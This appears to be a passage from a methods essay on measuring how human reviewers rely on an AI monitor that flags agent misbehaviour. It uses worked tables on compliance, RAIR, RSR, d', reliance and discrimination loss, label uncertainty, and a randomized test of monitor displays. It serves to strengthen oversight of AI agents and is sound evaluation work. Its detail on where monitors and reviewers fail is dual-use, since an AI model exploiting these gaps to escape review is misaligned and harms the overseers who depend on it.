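In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ask people for a judgement before and after they see the AI's advice. Without the first judgement, nobody can tell whether a person followed the advice or would have given the same answer anyway.

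Suppose a reviewer judges 200 transcripts in this way. The organisation has chosen them so that the monitor is wrong on 60 of them, because a sample of ordinary traffic would contain too few of its mistakes. The reviewer changes their answer only when it differs from the monitor's.

| Monitor's output and the truth | Transcripts | First answer right | Switched after disagreeing | Final answer right |
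|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, misbehaviour | 60 | 40 | 16 of 20 | 56 |
| Flag, harmless | 40 | 30 | 12 of 30 | 18 |
| Silence, misbehaviour | 20 | 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 |
| Silence, harmless | 80 | 70 | 8 of 10 | 78 |
| **Total** | **200** | **150** | **42 of 70** | **156** |

The next table shows the usual measures, calculated from these counts. H is the share of bad transcripts that the reviewer calls bad, and F is the share of harmless transcripts that the reviewer calls bad.

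| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | flags the reviewer accepts / all flags | 78 / 100 = 78% |
| Reliance on silence | silences the reviewer accepts / all silences | 94 / 100 = 94% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to a right monitor / cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the monitor right | 24 / 30 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | refusals to switch to a wrong monitor / cases where the reviewer was first right and the monitor wrong | 22 / 40 = 55% |
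| d' | z(H) − z(F) | 1.3 alone, 1.5 with the monitor |
| Criterion | −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2 | 0.32 alone, 0.08 with the monitor |

Compliance and reliance on silence describe what the reviewer did, but don't show whether the reviewer was right. The 78 flags a reviewer accepts could include all 60 real cases or only 38 of them.

RAIR and RSR do take account of who was right. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance, so this reviewer's main problem is giving up correct answers too easily. The problem is worse when the monitor is silent (RSR of 40%) than when it flags something (60%). Neither figure means much alone, because someone who always followed the monitor would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never did would have the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included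 examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

Combining the two into one score can be misleading because most advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People apparently followed the AI somewhat more overall, which raises the score when the AI is usually right.

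RAIR and RSR also leave out the 130 transcripts on which the reviewer and the monitor agreed at first, including 20 that both got wrong. Reviewers in the test also judge each transcript before seeing the monitor's verdict, whereas in ordinary work they already know that the monitor has flagged it. As described earlier, people who commit to an answer first may follow an AI less, so this kind of test could underestimate over-reliance in daily use.

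The rise in d' means that the reviewer became slightly better at the task with the monitor. The criterion measures how much evidence the reviewer demanded before calling a transcript bad, so its fall means that they became more willing to report misbehaviour. But d' doesn't show why the reviewer improved, because a poor reviewer would improve a great deal just by copying a good monitor.

### Loss against the best available decision

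None of these measures shows how well the reviewer could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It defines the reliance level as how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree. Here, the reviewer does so 42 of 70 times, or 60%.

Suppose a careful reviewer could split the 70 disagreements into two equal groups, perhaps by whether the monitor had received the user's full request. The monitor is right in 25 of the 35 disagreements where it had received the full request, and in only 5 of the 35 where it hadn't. The best policy is to follow the monitor in the first group and not in the second, so the best reliance level is 50%.

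| Policy | Transcripts judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 150 |
| What the reviewer did | 156 |
| Best choices at the reviewer's own reliance level of 60% | 160 |
| Best choices at the best reliance level of 50% | 165 |

Always following the monitor would give 140 correct judgements, so keeping the first answer is the better of the two simple policies. The monitor can add at most 15 correct judgements to that total. The reviewer gained 6 of the 15. The reviewer lost another 5 by following the monitor too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and the last 4 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Dividing by 15 gives a reliance loss of 33% and a discrimination loss of 27%.

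The two losses need different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. The original researchers had suggested that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this caused little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which a general warning would not have fixed.

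A panel that shows the same PPV for every flag should mainly reduce reliance loss, since it gives no information about which flags are right. Another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, in which people looked for fake hotel reviews, doesn't entirely fit this prediction. People who learned the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw heatmaps of its reasoning, but less discrimination loss. Perhaps those who learned the accuracy weighed it against their own confidence in each case.

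This method can also weight errors unequally, for instance by counting a miss as 20 times as bad as a needless escalation. But the best possible score is hard to estimate when no two transcripts are alike. If we treated every transcript as unique and assumed that an ideal reviewer would know the truth about each disagreement, the best score would rise from 165 to 180, and the actual reviewer would have achieved only a fifth of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues used a generous estimate of this kind, but checked it against a more cautious one that groups similar cases. The best score is much easier to calculate in artificial tasks such as the factory simulation in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), where the researchers set people's own d' to 1 or 2.3 and fixed the payoffs.

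### One decision, several labels

Researchers haven't agreed on which measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance, 8 measured under-reliance, 10 reported RAIR and 9 reported RSR.

The studies also score the same outcome differently. Suppose a reviewer wrongly thinks a transcript is harmless, the monitor misses the misbehaviour too, and the reviewer keeps the original answer. Ten studies use what the review calls the traditional view and count this as over-reliance, because the final answer agrees with wrong advice. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and leave the case out, because the advice didn't change the answer. The last two use a third scheme and classify it as "detrimental reliance".

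In the example, the monitor was wrong about 60 transcripts, and the reviewer's final answer agreed with it on 38 of them. The traditional view gives an over-reliance rate of 63%. On Schemmer and colleagues' view the rate is 45%, because the reviewer's first answer was right for 40 of the 60 transcripts and the reviewer switched to the monitor's wrong answer on 18 of those 40. Both rates are useful, since the first measures the share of the monitor's mistakes that remain after review, and the second measures the share of the reviewer's correct first answers that were lost to those mistakes. A report that gives only one over-reliance rate should state which definition it uses.

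### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures depend on knowing when the monitor was right. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much results can change when the reference labels change. They asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, as judged by the labels in the public database that the images came from.

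A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images without seeing the old labels, and classed 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the other 27, the AI raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%. This increase was not significant in the main analysis, though two other tests found a small benefit.

| Labels and images | Share of decisions that accepted a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|
| Old labels, all 50 images | 15.6% |
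| Old labels, the 27 clear images | 11.4% |
| New labels, the same 27 images | 7.8% |

About half of the drop came from leaving out unclear images and the other half from the new labels. The students' decisions did not change. The new labels reclassified 101 acceptances of the AI's answer on three images from over-reliance to appropriate reliance, and 51 on two other images in the opposite direction.

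The results also depended on how unclear images were counted. Most over-reliance consisted of accepting a false alarm if they all counted as healthy, but all of it consisted of accepting a miss if they all counted as diseased. The new labels may not be better than the old ones, since the three panel members often disagreed before they discussed the images. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the results were unstable across two sets of expert labels.

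Labels for agent transcripts are probably at least as uncertain. In the example with 200 transcripts, the reviewer switched to the monitor's answer on 12 false alarms. If six of these were actually misbehaviour, correcting those labels, only 3% of the total, would raise RSR from 55% to 65% and RAIR from 80% to 83%. An organisation should have people label test cases without seeing the monitor's verdict and let them answer "unclear". It should then report the results twice, counting the unclear cases once as misbehaviour and once as harmless.

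### An instruction to stay sceptical

One way to reduce over-reliance is to tell people to be sceptical. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this at Paderborn University with 131 people in four small experiments. Participants sorted geometric shapes by hidden rules or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in the first session. In the second, they saw advice supposedly from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to 45% before returning to 90%.

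Everyone learned that the AI was good at the task but made some mistakes. The researchers told one group to use its answers, and the other to use them cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on them. They then calculated how much each person's d' changed between the sessions, overall and separately for images where the AI's advice was right and images where it was wrong.

| Change in d' | Told to be sceptical | Not told to be sceptical |
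|---|---|---|
| All images | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |

People who were told to be sceptical gained less from right advice, and the data suggest that this difference was real. They may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract says the instruction made performance worse. Its discussion is more cautious, describing no change overall, with a small tendency to get worse. The discussion's description fits the evidence better because the estimates for the two groups overlap. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit.

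Splitting d' this way reveals changes that an overall score would average out. Peters and Scharlau interpret a gain from right advice with almost no loss from wrong advice as appropriate reliance. This is a demanding standard. The advice was right about 80% of the time, and an average participant working alone about two thirds of the time. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best to follow all of it, even though they would then have done very badly whenever it was wrong. So a loss from wrong advice doesn't prove that a person relied on the AI too much.

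The experiment also shows that trust and behaviour can diverge. People trusted the AI less after its accuracy fell, and their trust did not recover when the advice improved. But they performed as well with the later advice as they had at the start, so they were apparently still using it.

Other attempts to make people more critical have had a similar drawback. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Warnings may work better if they stay visible. In one study that Peters and Scharlau cite, a disclaimer that stayed visible reduced over-reliance. These results suggest leaving a general warning such as "this monitor makes mistakes" off a monitor's panel unless a test shows that it helps.

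### A test of two displays

To test whether the sample panel works better than the developer's figures (a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%), an organisation should randomly assign each reviewer to one of the two displays. Randomly assigning transcripts would not work, because a reviewer who has read on the sample panel that 1 flag in 12 is right will remember it when the next transcript comes with the developer's figures.

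The participants should be people who do the job, but in 20 of the 22 studies in the 2026 review they were novices. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested disclaimers and other aids on two tasks, warns that results from one task may not carry over to another. Reviewers should also have their usual number of flags, deadlines and other duties, because students in the chemical-plant experiments ignored more alarms when they had an extra task. The main test should not ask reviewers for a judgement before they see the flag, because they don't make one at work. To measure d' without the monitor, a third group can judge the same transcripts without knowing which ones the monitor flagged.

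Planted cases and carefully labelled flags provide **known answers** for finished transcripts, but when reviewers pause a running agent, nobody finds out what it would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still allows a comparison between groups of reviewers. Suppose each group gets 1,000 alerts at random. Reviewers shown the developer's figures pause 100 runs, and 20 of the other 900 turn out badly. Reviewers shown the panel pause 150, and 10 of the other 850 turn out badly. Both groups should have had about the same number of dangerous runs, so the panel group probably stopped 10 more of them but also paused 40 more harmless ones.

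To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of real cases that reviewers escalate, the test needs about 290 independent judgements of real cases per display. Judgements by the same reviewer tend to be alike, which raises the number needed. If each reviewer judges 12 real cases, and judgements by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.05, the test needs about 450 judgements per display, or 38 reviewers.

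At the real PPV of 1 in 12, each of the 76 reviewers would have to read 144 flags, or about 1,800 hours of work in total. If the organisation adds real cases until they make up 1 in 4, the total falls to about 600 hours. The panel would then have to show "1 in 4", and the organisation would have to apply the measured rates to the 90 real and 999 false flags in ordinary traffic. Because of the prevalence effect, it should still check the result with a smaller test at the real rate. With only six reviewers per display, each judging 12 real cases, a test could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

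The organisation should choose which outcomes to measure, and how much harm to assign to each error, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it may pick out a chance finding. In the X-ray study, extraverted students were significantly less accurate under the old labels, but under the new labels the association disappeared and even reversed.

Total harm is a sensible main outcome. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless escalation, and the results for ordinary traffic look like this.

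| | Developer's figures | Sample panel |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases escalated, out of 90 | 63 | 72 |
| Harmless flags escalated, out of 999 | 150 | 250 |
| Reviewer's d' | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Total harm, in needless escalations | 690 | 610 |

The panel has made reviewers more willing to escalate, but no better at telling real cases from harmless ones. The extra escalation reduces total harm when misses are weighted as heavily as they are here. If a miss were only 5 times as bad, total harm would be lower with the developer's figures (285) than with the panel (340).

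To measure how much reviewers rely on the absence of a flag, the organisation can give them an hour to spend as they like and count how many unflagged transcripts they open and how many planted problems that the monitor missed they find. It can then compare the two displays as follows.

| Result with the panel | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Reviewers escalate more harmless flags without finding more real cases, or confirm flags without opening them | Over-reliance on flags |
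| They open fewer unflagged transcripts and find fewer planted misses, with no gain elsewhere | Over-reliance on silence |
| They dismiss more real cases, and total harm rises | Under-reliance on flags |
| They spend more time on unflagged transcripts, find few extra misses and leave flags unread | Under-reliance on silence |
| They escalate more real cases and no more harmless ones | Better discrimination |
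| The difference in harm is close to zero, and its 95% range excludes any difference worth acting on | No important effect |
| The difference is close to zero, but the range is wide | The test was too small to tell |

The organisation should repeat the test with new transcripts after perhaps eight weeks, and keep both displays in use until then. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies have examined how reliance changes over time. An early advantage for the panel may disappear as reviewers learn the PPV from experience, and the panel would then be useful mainly for training new reviewers. The organisation should also track the share of flags that the panel group dismisses unopened, since a rise would be an early sign that the low PPV is discouraging reviewers.
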